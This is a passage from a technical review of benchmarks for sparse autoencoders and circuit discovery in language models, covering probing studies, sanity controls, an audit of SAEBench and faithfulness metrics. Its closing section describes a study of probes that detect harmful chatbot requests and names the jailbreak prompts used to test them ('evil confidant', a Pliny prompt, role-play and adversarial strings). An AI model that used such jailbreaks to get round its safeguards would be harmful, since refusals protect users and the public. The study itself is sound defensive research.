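*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests SAEs on probing, where the researchers thought SAEs might have an advantage. An ordinary probe has to find a concept among thousands of coordinates that mean little individually. If an SAE has already found the concepts a model uses, a probe only has to pick the right latents, which should help most when training data are scarce or unreliable. The team included Rajamanoharan, who led the work on Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, and Nanda, who also worked on SAEBench, so it was hardly hostile to SAEs.

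"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" collects 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, which SAEBench later added as sae-probes. The questions include whether an athlete is a basketball player, whether a headline appeared on the front page, and whether a tweet expresses happiness. The paper's SAE probe works much like SAEBench's sparse probing, but usually uses 16 or 128 latents. The baselines are logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks, all applied directly to the model's activations.

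A researcher who tries many SAE probes and reports the best test score will sometimes beat a baseline by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this by picking the method with the best validation score for each dataset, then recording its score on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without, to see whether SAE probes improve a researcher's toolkit.

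| Condition | What they varied | Result on Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Balanced data, up to 1,024 training examples | SAE probe chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average score slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe worse than logistic regression |
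| Shifted data | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, 8 datasets | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions the validation data are misleading, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In the other conditions, SAE probes often scored best on the validation data, but choosing them on that basis didn't raise the average test score.

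One dataset shows how an SAE can fail on shifted data. The task is to detect the phrase "living room". One latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations. It was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one, so it had learned something closer to the English phrase than to the concept of a living room.

An earlier Anthropic report found a slight advantage for SAE probes, but it used only one dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues think its baseline was also too weak. The Anthropic researchers took the highest value of each latent and each raw coordinate across the text. This suits latents, which are mostly zero, but works badly for raw coordinates. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the method on 60 of their datasets. The SAE's win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6% against a baseline that reads only the last token. When they added a baseline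 that learns which tokens to attend to, the win rate dropped to 8.7%.

They also tested SAEBench's own SAEs on these datasets. Newer designs, including Matryoshka, did slightly better than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant. A design can therefore clearly outperform others on absorption or SCR but be hardly any better for ordinary probing.

Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect list of a model's features might help a probe only a little. Their results are strong evidence against using current SAEs as routine classifiers but weaker evidence about whether SAE latents match the model's features.

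### SAEs with random parts

Another way to test SAEs is to prevent part of them from learning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes three controls of this kind, which the researchers trained alongside normal SAEs with about 74,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

- The frozen decoder SAE gives every latent a random direction that never changes. Only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder SAE uses fixed random weights to decide what each latent responds to. It learns only the latents' thresholds and directions.
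- The soft-frozen decoder SAE starts with random directions and lets them move slightly. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

If a metric measures whether an SAE has found the model's features, these controls should score badly on it. The next table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
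|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The researchers conclude that their controls match trained SAEs, but no single control does so on every metric. They highlight scores of 0.69 on sparse probing, from the frozen decoder, and 0.73 on RAVEL, from the soft-frozen decoder. Trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, across two language models and three layers.

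Sparse probing uses only the encoder, so the proper control for this metric is the frozen encoder SAE. It scored 0.638, well below the trained SAE and close to the 0.65 for raw coordinates. The frozen decoder SAE has a trained encoder, so its good probing score is not surprising.

Some of the RAVEL ties are also uninformative. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53, barely better than changing nothing.

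Layer 12 is harder to dismiss because both the trained and the soft-frozen SAE clearly work there. But soft-frozen directions are not really random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the 0.6 to about 0.3, yet the RAVEL score fell only to 0.681. An SAE can therefore do well on RAVEL with directions that only roughly match the model's features, perhaps because the mask learns from labels and can combine many such directions.

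### An untrained language model

Karvonen and colleagues tried a different control, using SAEs trained normally on an untrained language model. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, once with the model's final weights and once with its random initial weights.

The SAEs from the trained model did much better on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal (SCR) than those from the untrained model, which did about as well as raw coordinates or worse. This is reassuring because it means these two metrics depend on something the language model learned.

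On automated interpretability, the trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher than those from a network with random weights. This may be because a random network's activations still carry information about the input word, and a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe.

On targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the SAEs from the untrained model scored higher than those from the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this. TPP is based on drops in probe accuracy and is meant for comparing SAEs on the same language model. Probes on the untrained model start out less accurate, so a drop of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing in both models. This caution is sensible, but it doesn't fully explain the higher score, since a less accurate probe has less room to fall. Perhaps its accuracy is also easier to disturb. SCR depends on probe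 accuracy too, so the trained model's lead on that metric should be treated with the same caution.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

SAEs do clearly beat simpler units in one of SAEBench's comparisons, automated interpretability, where the Gemma Scope SAEs scored well above neurons, principal components and raw coordinates. The controls show that this result gives little information about the language model, but a long list of describable latents can still be useful.

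In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs against the pessimism that followed AxBench and the probing study, which had led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAEs lower priority. They point out that in both studies the researcher names a concept and the method has to detect it or steer towards it, which existing tools already do well. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher is looking for an unknown concept, as in "What makes people click on a headline?" or "What does a model represent after writing the first line of a poem?" A probe can't help until someone supplies labels for a particular concept, whereas an SAE provides thousands of candidates, which a researcher can search for the ones that predict clicks.

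An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the original activation, and it usually contains less. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs should therefore do worse at detection. But a representation with less information can still be easier to learn from. Kantamneni and colleagues tested for that advantage and didn't find it.

Their study also includes two small discoveries about datasets. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, but it conflicted with many of the labels. The labels were often wrong. On 1,000 sentences, a vote among three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. Another latent helped distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing, but it was mostly active on full stops. The AI texts in that dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a classifier could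 do well without learning anything about style.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found both problems with logistic regression, by examining texts where it disagreed with the labels or was most active. They count this against SAEs, but they checked the baseline only after the latents had revealed the problems, when they knew what to look for. The single latent was also considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, probably because a classifier trained on wrong labels learns some of the mistakes. They acknowledge that SAEs have another advantage, since an SAE can list several separate features that contribute to an answer, while a probe gives one broad direction per question.

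The argument for discovery fits these results, but AxBench and the 113 datasets can't confirm it, because every task in them starts with a known concept. How much the random controls matter depends on what someone wants to discover. To help explain why people click on headlines, a latent only has to track something real in the headlines, and even a partly random SAE might provide one that does. But a latent used to explain how a model writes a poem has to match something the model uses, and a readable description alone doesn't show that it does.

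## How reliable are the benchmark scores?

A score difference between two SAEs on SAEBench means little if it would disappear on a second run, or if the higher score doesn't reflect better latents. In May 2026 Chanin, who built SAEBench with Karvonen and colleagues, published an audit that checked for both problems. It covers sparse probing, its newer version sae-probes, automated interpretability, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP).

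### Five runs of the same test

Some steps in SAEBench are random, such as the choice of latents for the language model to describe, so the same SAE gets a slightly different score each time. Chanin ran each test five times on the Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, the number that determines these choices.

The spread of the five scores gives the smallest difference that a researcher can trust after testing two SAEs once each. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, this difference is

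$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The √2 is there because both SAEs' scores vary. The 2.78 sets the confidence level at 95%. It would be 1.96 if the standard deviation were known exactly, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it.

For sae-probes with five latents, $s$ is 0.002, so the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.002, or about 0.008. For TPP with 50 latents removed, $s$ is 0.021 and the smallest reliable difference is 0.083. The SAE's average TPP score is 0.094, so another SAE would have to score almost twice as high before one run of each could show that it was better.

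| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
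| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

RAVEL's overall score varies less from run to run than the cause and isolation scores that make it up. Those two scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, so they must move in opposite directions and nearly cancel out. Telling two methods apart by the cause score alone requires a difference of 0.075.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. Chanin reports a threshold of about 1.6 $s$ with three runs per SAE and 1.0 $s$ with five, but the formula in the paper gives about 2.3 $s$ and 1.5 $s$. Even with five runs, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.03 for TPP with 50 latents removed, which is a third of the average score.

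Chanin repeated the exercise on a smaller Gemma Scope SAE and on SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. The same metrics were noisy, but some standard deviations differed by a factor of about two, so the thresholds in the table are only a rule of thumb for other SAEs. The thresholds also cover only the noise in the test, and two SAEs of the same design trained from different seeds can differ by more than this.

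### Scores during training

Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, saving each one at 28 points over 1.5 billion tokens to see how the scores changed. Reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability and the overall RAVEL score all improved with training. SCR and TPP fell in all four SAEs when the tests removed 500 latents. SCR also fell in both BatchTopK SAEs when the test removed ten. TPP rose when the test removed ten latents or fewer, and fell when it removed 50 or more.

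Chanin calls the decline a clear red flag because it implies that an SAE gets worse the more it is trained. The suspicion is reasonable, but the decline could partly reflect a real loss of quality. Training optimizes for reconstruction and sparsity, and feature absorption shows that an SAE can improve on both while its latents get worse. The decline therefore can't show that the benchmark is unreliable without a separate measure of quality.

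The audit also tests whether the metrics can distinguish SAEs that are nearly alike, since most proposed improvements are small. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many smaller dictionaries each training step used. Each metric's score then varies with the variant, the training seed, and the checkpoint within a training run.

Even in pure noise, the variants will appear to explain some of the variation. In 5,000 simulations of such noise, their share exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000, so Chanin used 20% as the threshold for a reliable difference. Only seven of 34 metrics passed it. Four are basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that are not dead. The others are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and the overall RAVEL score. For ordinary sparse probing with one latent,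 the variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%.

The count of 34 treats every setting as a separate metric, including 14 versions of SCR and TPP, which makes the suite look somewhat worse than it is. The four variants may also be about equally good, in which case a metric should show no difference between them. Their reconstruction differs consistently, but this doesn't mean that their latents also differ.

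On nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant came first for each of the three seeds. These include SCR and TPP with ten latents removed and sparse probing with one latent. If the winners were random, this would happen 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 metrics, so the nine cases add no evidence by themselves, as Chanin acknowledges. But they do show that a researcher who trained each variant only once could announce a winner that would lose with the next seed.

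The metrics agreed more about the four SAEs with larger differences. The average correlation between two metrics' rankings was 0.44 for those SAEs and 0.08 for the similar variants. SAEBench is therefore more reliable for choosing between designs than for tuning a single design.

### Activations made from known features

A metric can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked for this using artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from 16,384 features with known directions. The activations have only 768 dimensions, so the directions must overlap. On average, the cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15.

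The software makes each activation as follows:

1. It decides which features are active. The commonest have a base probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and weak correlations make some features tend to occur together.
2. It enforces a hierarchy. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time, much as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.
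3. It gives each active feature a value, typically between 4 and 5, and raises or lowers a child's value with its parent's.
4. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its value and adds the results to a constant vector.

In symbols,

$$a = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its value (zero if it is inactive) and $b$ is the constant vector. An average of 34 features are active at once. The SAE sees only $a$, while the researcher knows everything on the right-hand side.

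*SynthSAEBench* uses two scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity between latents and features, after pairing them so that their directions match as closely as possible. The F1 score measures how well each latent detects its closest feature, penalizing both missed cases and false alarms.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both, with an F1 of about 0.88, but linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the gap must come from the SAEs themselves, because every feature in this data is a direction. But the experiment's design causes part of the gap, because the SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which encourages them to mix features. The researchers chose these sizes because they expect a real language model to have more features than any SAE has latents.

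They also found a new case in which good reconstruction was misleading. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution from the activation before picking the next. It had the best reconstruction of the five designs but poor latents. When they reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its MCC and F1 got worse. It was using accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild the activation without finding the features.

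### Do better SAEs get better scores?

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, five designs at seven levels of L0 each, and wrote artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. The sparse probing version consisted of 92 yes-or-no questions about whether a feature, or a combination of features, is active. TPP used groups of four sibling features in place of professions, and SCR used pairs of features from different trees. The next table gives the correlation between each score's ranking of the 35 SAEs and their ranking by MCC, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

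| Metric | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features, 1 latent | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing for single features, 16 latents | 0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 |

Sparse probing tracks true quality fairly well, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, almost every SAE was over 99% accurate at detecting single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

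TPP did not correlate with MCC when ten latents were removed. With 500 removed, the correlation was 0.60, but it was even higher (0.71) for rare features that the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn. A sound metric shouldn't correlate with quality on those features, so TPP is probably measuring something else.

SCR is harder to judge. With ten latents removed, it tracked MCC almost as well as sparse probing did. But Chanin built a perfect dictionary, whose latents were the 4,096 most frequent features with exactly the right values, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Removing a fixed number of latents may explain this. If one latent holds the whole unwanted concept, removing the other nine can only do harm. That would also fit the negative correlation with 500 latents removed, though Chanin doesn't test this explanation.

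Chanin also deliberately damaged a real Gemma Scope SAE by shuffling its latents' directions. Each latent still responded to the same texts but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP dropped to about zero. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability hardly changed, because they don't use the directions. The most repeatable probing test in the suite would therefore fail to detect a fault that makes an SAE useless for changing a model's behaviour.

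### Limits of the audit

The work on training and on similar variants used one layer of one language model, Gemma-2-2B. Chanin couldn't check automated interpretability or RAVEL against known features, since both need real text or a real language model. The audit leaves out the absorption metric because that metric diagnoses a single fault, and the unlearning metric because it needs a chat model. Only sparse probing, SCR and TPP have therefore been tested against known features.

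That test depends on the artificial data being realistic, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how they are related. When Chanin changed how often features were active or how much their values varied, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each setting was tested with only five trained SAEs, so the exact correlations are uncertain. Researchers also can't know which setting resembles a real model.

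### What remains of Matryoshka's lead

The case that Karvonen and colleagues made for Matryoshka SAEs rested on five metrics.

| Metric | Matryoshka's position | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Best | Not tested |
| RAVEL | Best | Repeatable and improves with training, but not checked against known features |
| Sparse probing | Near best | Tracks true quality, but has trouble separating similar SAEs |
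| SCR | Best | Fairly repeatable, but inconsistently related to true quality |
| TPP | Best | Very noisy and unrelated to true quality with few latents removed |

TPP should no longer count in comparisons of SAEs. With 20 latents removed, the setting SAEBench mainly reports, the 65,000-latent SAE averaged 0.045, while the smallest reliable difference between scores was about 0.063, larger than the score itself. Matryoshka's lead held at several values of L0, so it may not be pure noise, but it is still weak evidence of a better SAE because TPP is unrelated to quality.

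Chanin would drop SCR as well. Matryoshka's lead of 30–40% is too large to be noise in the test. On an SAE that scores 0.263 with 20 latents removed, a 30% lead is about 0.08, and the smallest reliable difference is 0.03. But SCR at this setting fell by about 0.07 per billion tokens as the BatchTopK SAEs trained, and hardly changed in a Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50. Part of the lead therefore comes from a decline in BatchTopK's scores that may or may not reflect worse SAEs. SCR is weak evidence for Matryoshka, but probably better than none, because it tracked MCC on the main artificial dataset when few latents were removed.

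Sparse probing is reliable enough, but Matryoshka SAEs have only a small advantage on it. The audit does not undermine the absorption or RAVEL results. The absorption gap is very large, and RAVEL is the only one of the five metrics that tests the language model's own answers. The MCC and F1 results on artificial data also favour Matryoshka, although *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found the opposite. There is still a good case that Matryoshka SAEs absorb less and separate facts better, but "best on five of eight metrics" overstates the evidence for them.

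### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

The evidence on circuits comes from many smaller studies, mostly outside MIB. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed that a circuit's score can depend heavily on details of the test. Wang and colleagues had reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, but the same circuit could score above 100% or below 0% when Miller and colleagues varied the test. Ablating single connections instead of whole components raised the score. Replacing activations with those from another sentence instead of with averages lowered it, as did ablating at every token instead of at particular ones.

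The scores even depended on whether sentences were combined before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4 / 4.1, or 98%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. On real data, Miller and colleagues found scores for individual sentences in the tens of thousands of percent.

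They also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit can leave this connection out if the test ablates activations by replacing them with those from another input, but needs it if the test replaces them with zeros. The correct circuit therefore depends on the type of ablation, and all three discovery methods they tried recovered it perfectly when they used the same ablation as the test.

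MIB uses the same ablation for every method it scores, but the scores might not hold under another one. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a circuit that EAP-IG found for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B. The circuit scored a perfect 1.00 in a patching test, but only 0.35 when the researchers set everything outside it to zero. The lower score means that the circuit can't do the task by itself, but it doesn't prove the circuit wrong, because zeroing also destroys what the patching test's two inputs have in common.

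Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size and counted how often the worse one scored higher on faithfulness. For circuits from EAP-IG, this happened in 24.4% of pairs when they replaced activations with those from other inputs, as MIB does, and in 46.2% when they replaced them with averages, close to the 50% expected by chance. They measured faithfulness by comparing all the output probabilities rather than the logit difference, so MIB's error rate may be different.

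Scores also depend on how researchers extract the circuit. Many keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, even if the method chose only a few of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen edges. MIB largely avoids this because it counts and tests individual edges.

### Noise in the test examples

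A faithfulness score also depends on which examples are in the test set. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured this by drawing two random samples from the same test set, with repeats allowed, and scoring the same circuit on both. For circuits with 5% of a model's edges, the median gap was 5.6 percentage points. In one case it was about 122 points, because the empty circuit scored almost the same as the full model. Faithfulness divides by the difference between these two scores, so when that difference is tiny, small changes in the circuit's score become large changes in faithfulness.

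This noise matters for MIB because its best CMD scores are close together. MIB tests every method on the same examples, so some of the noise affects them all in the same way. CMD also combines results from several circuit sizes, which should reduce the noise further. But a test set of colour questions has only 50 examples, so small differences there are probably weak evidence that one method is better than another.

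*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traced most of the extreme scores on single sentences to the same division problem. The worst scores came from sentences on which the model's own behaviour hardly changed between the original and the counterfactual. These scores are less alarming than they look, because the actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those sentences than elsewhere. MIB averages over examples before it divides, which protects it from most such cases.

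### Different samples, different circuits

The scores could stay steady even if the circuits changed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much the circuits found by EAP-IG change with the data. They drew 100 random samples with replacement from each dataset and ran EAP-IG on each sample. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. For example, two circuits of ten edges that share seven have a Jaccard index of 7/13, or 0.54.

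The index of similarity between pairs of circuits averaged 0.56 across three tasks and three models. It averaged 0.79 when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts, though the 0.80 isn't strictly comparable because they did not paraphrase the prompts for one task. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8, based on at least 100 samples, for calling a circuit stable.

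The instability arises partly because each edge's true effect varies from sentence to sentence. When the researchers measured these effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With estimates from plain EAP, it was often larger than the mean. An edge near the cut-off can therefore easily be in the circuit for one sample and out for the next.

The analyst's choices had an even larger effect. On one task in the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B, changing how EAP-IG combined the scores and which ablation it used produced two circuits with a Jaccard index of only 0.09. But the circuits had only 10 and 28 edges, so the index could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger had contained the smaller. Many of the Llama circuits also worked badly. On IOI, they had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on about 70% of inputs or more. Their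 sensitivity to settings is therefore less worrying than it would be in circuits that worked well.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) removes the effect of size by comparing only circuits with the same number of edges. It also uses a much coarser measure, the band of layers that a circuit mainly points to. Two defensible analyses disagreed about the band 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The method therefore does better than chance, but a researcher who reports that a behaviour sits in the middle layers could well get another answer with equally reasonable settings.

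Part of this variation comes from EAP-IG's formula, and Wu and colleagues propose a correction called CEAP. EAP-IG gives the slope at every step between the two inputs the same weight, while CEAP weights it by how far the edge's signal moves in that step:

$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

$K$ is the number of steps from the counterfactual to the original, $a^k$ is the edge's signal after $k$ steps, and $g^k$ is the slope of the output at that point. Suppose the signal goes from 0 to 4 in the first step and from 4 to 5 in the second. The output rises by 1 per unit until the signal reaches 4, then stays flat, so the true change in output is 4. The slopes are 1 and 0, so EAP-IG gives 5 × (1 + 0)/2 = 2.5 and CEAP gives 1 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 4.

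Wu and colleagues compared circuits from four samples of 1,000 sentences each, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were similarly faithful, so better estimates can reduce the instability.

Wu and colleagues don't think better estimates can remove the effect of wording. When they found a separate circuit for each sentence in a subject-verb agreement task, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups with almost no edges in common, depending on the sentence pattern. The stability under paraphrasing that Méloux and colleagues found may not contradict this, because their circuits came from scores averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between sentences. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways.

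### When different circuits do the same thing

Two circuits with few edges in common may carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a task where the model must repeat a token from earlier in a sequence. They used ACDC, an older method that removes edges one at a time, to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models, some for common tokens and some for rare ones.

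Edges found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the method detected the difference. They conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits each time.

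If EAP-IG does the same, its instability has little effect on MIB's faithfulness scores, since any of the interchangeable circuits would score about the same. The instability still matters a great deal to someone who wants to name the components responsible for a behaviour. The sentence patterns that Wu and colleagues studied may be a different case. In one of their examples, patching a circuit from one sentence, which was meant to encourage plural verbs, made the model favour singular verbs on another sentence.

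Some newer methods try to keep only the stable part of a circuit. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the search under many settings and records how often each edge appears, separating a core from edges that depend on the analyst's choices. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeatedly deletes random parts of the dataset and includes a component only if it is selected often enough. Over 40 seeds on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, its circuits had an average overlap of 0.97. This stability is built into the method and doesn't show that the circuits are correct, because a search that always made the same mistake would be just as stable. The *CIRCUS* experiments cover only short factual prompts in models with one to two billion parameters.

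## Did shared benchmarks change which methods researchers favour?

There is little direct evidence that shared benchmarks changed which methods researchers favour. Matryoshka training did best on most of SAEBench's concept tests, and Google DeepMind used it in its largest release of SAEs, but the technical paper for that release gives no SAEBench scores. EAP-IG is now a common baseline in circuit research, but some researchers already favoured it before MIB ranked it first, and some of them helped build MIB. When Google DeepMind decided to do less SAE research, it relied mainly on comparisons outside SAEBench and MIB.

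### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs trained at three places in every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes SAEs that combine JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, which is possible because JumpReLU only determines which latents are active. SAEBench's published results don't cover this combination, because its Matryoshka SAEs used BatchTopK.

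McDougall and colleagues say they chose JumpReLU because it offers a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than other designs, and because it lets researchers penalise latents that are active too often, which tend to be harder to interpret. However, SAEBench found that BatchTopK and TopK both reconstructed better than JumpReLU at an L0 below 100.

An ordinary L0 penalty can't single out very frequent latents because it depends only on the average number of latents active per token. The penalty is the same for two latents each active on 10% of tokens as for one active on 19% and another on 1%. If the penalty also includes the squares of these frequencies, the first pair adds 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 and the second adds 0.0361 + 0.0001 = 0.0362, so training discourages the very frequent latent. With a penalty of this general kind, McDougall and colleagues eliminated every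 latent active on more than 10% of tokens. They also experimented with BatchTopK but released only JumpReLU SAEs.

The technical paper barely explains why the team used Matryoshka training. The public announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), says it helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and fixes flaws in the first Gemma Scope. Feature absorption is probably one of these flaws, since Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues had found a clear case of it in those earlier SAEs. McDougall and colleagues still list it as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting.

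The evaluations McDougall and colleagues ran don't settle the matter either. They measure reconstruction against L0, how much the reconstructions harm the language model's predictions, how often latents are active, and how latents score on automated interpretability, but not absorption or disentanglement, which were the main reasons to prefer Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench. The only result specific to Matryoshka training is that latents early in the order are active more often than later ones, as its designers would expect. McDougall and colleagues write that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality. They cite the earlier tests on board games and IOI, but not SAEBench.

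### SAEBench in other SAE research

Chanin calls SAEBench the "de-facto standard" and describes a cycle in which researchers use its metrics to justify small changes to SAEs, and later work builds on whichever version scored best. Chanin helped build the suite and is giving a judgement rather than a count of papers, but some of the work already discussed fits the description. Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench's tests to argue for Matryoshka SAEs, with absorption as a central result. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used three of the eight metrics. Chanin also trained a collection of Matryoshka SAEs, which is dated April 2025 on Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b* page and listed there next to the original Gemma Scope.

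A November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives a different impression. They compare ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but leave out Matryoshka SAEs. They describe JumpReLU and TopK as the most commonly reported designs for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and they suggest Gated or JumpReLU for the middle layers of the residual stream. They list Gemma Scope 2 simply as a set of JumpReLU SAEs.

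The survey by Barez and colleagues does cite SAEBench as evidence that better reconstruction doesn't reliably improve results on other tasks. It also cites SAEBench for the upper end of a common range of *k*, from 32 to 150. The highest L0 target in Gemma Scope 2 is also 150, the top of the range that SAEBench recommends, though McDougall and colleagues don't give a source for that figure. Researchers seem to have taken up SAEBench's warning about reconstruction more widely than its ranking of designs.

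### Detecting harmful intent

In a 2024 progress update, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them. A year later, the team gave that research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in a March 2025 report on whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot.

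They wanted a task that people outside interpretability cared about and on which SAEs might have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe can learn accidental patterns in its training data, such as differences in formatting. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE latents to rely on the relevant concepts, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B and tested them on prompts from different sources. They also altered some prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests, or with instructions that made a harmful-looking prompt harmless.

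| | Training | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of prompts | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Two role-play prompts, a "cocky genius" prompt, a string of adversarial text | An "evil confidant" prompt and one by the jailbreaker Pliny |
| Harmless instructions | Count the words in the prompt, or ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat the prompt in capitals, or find synonyms for its key words |
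| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

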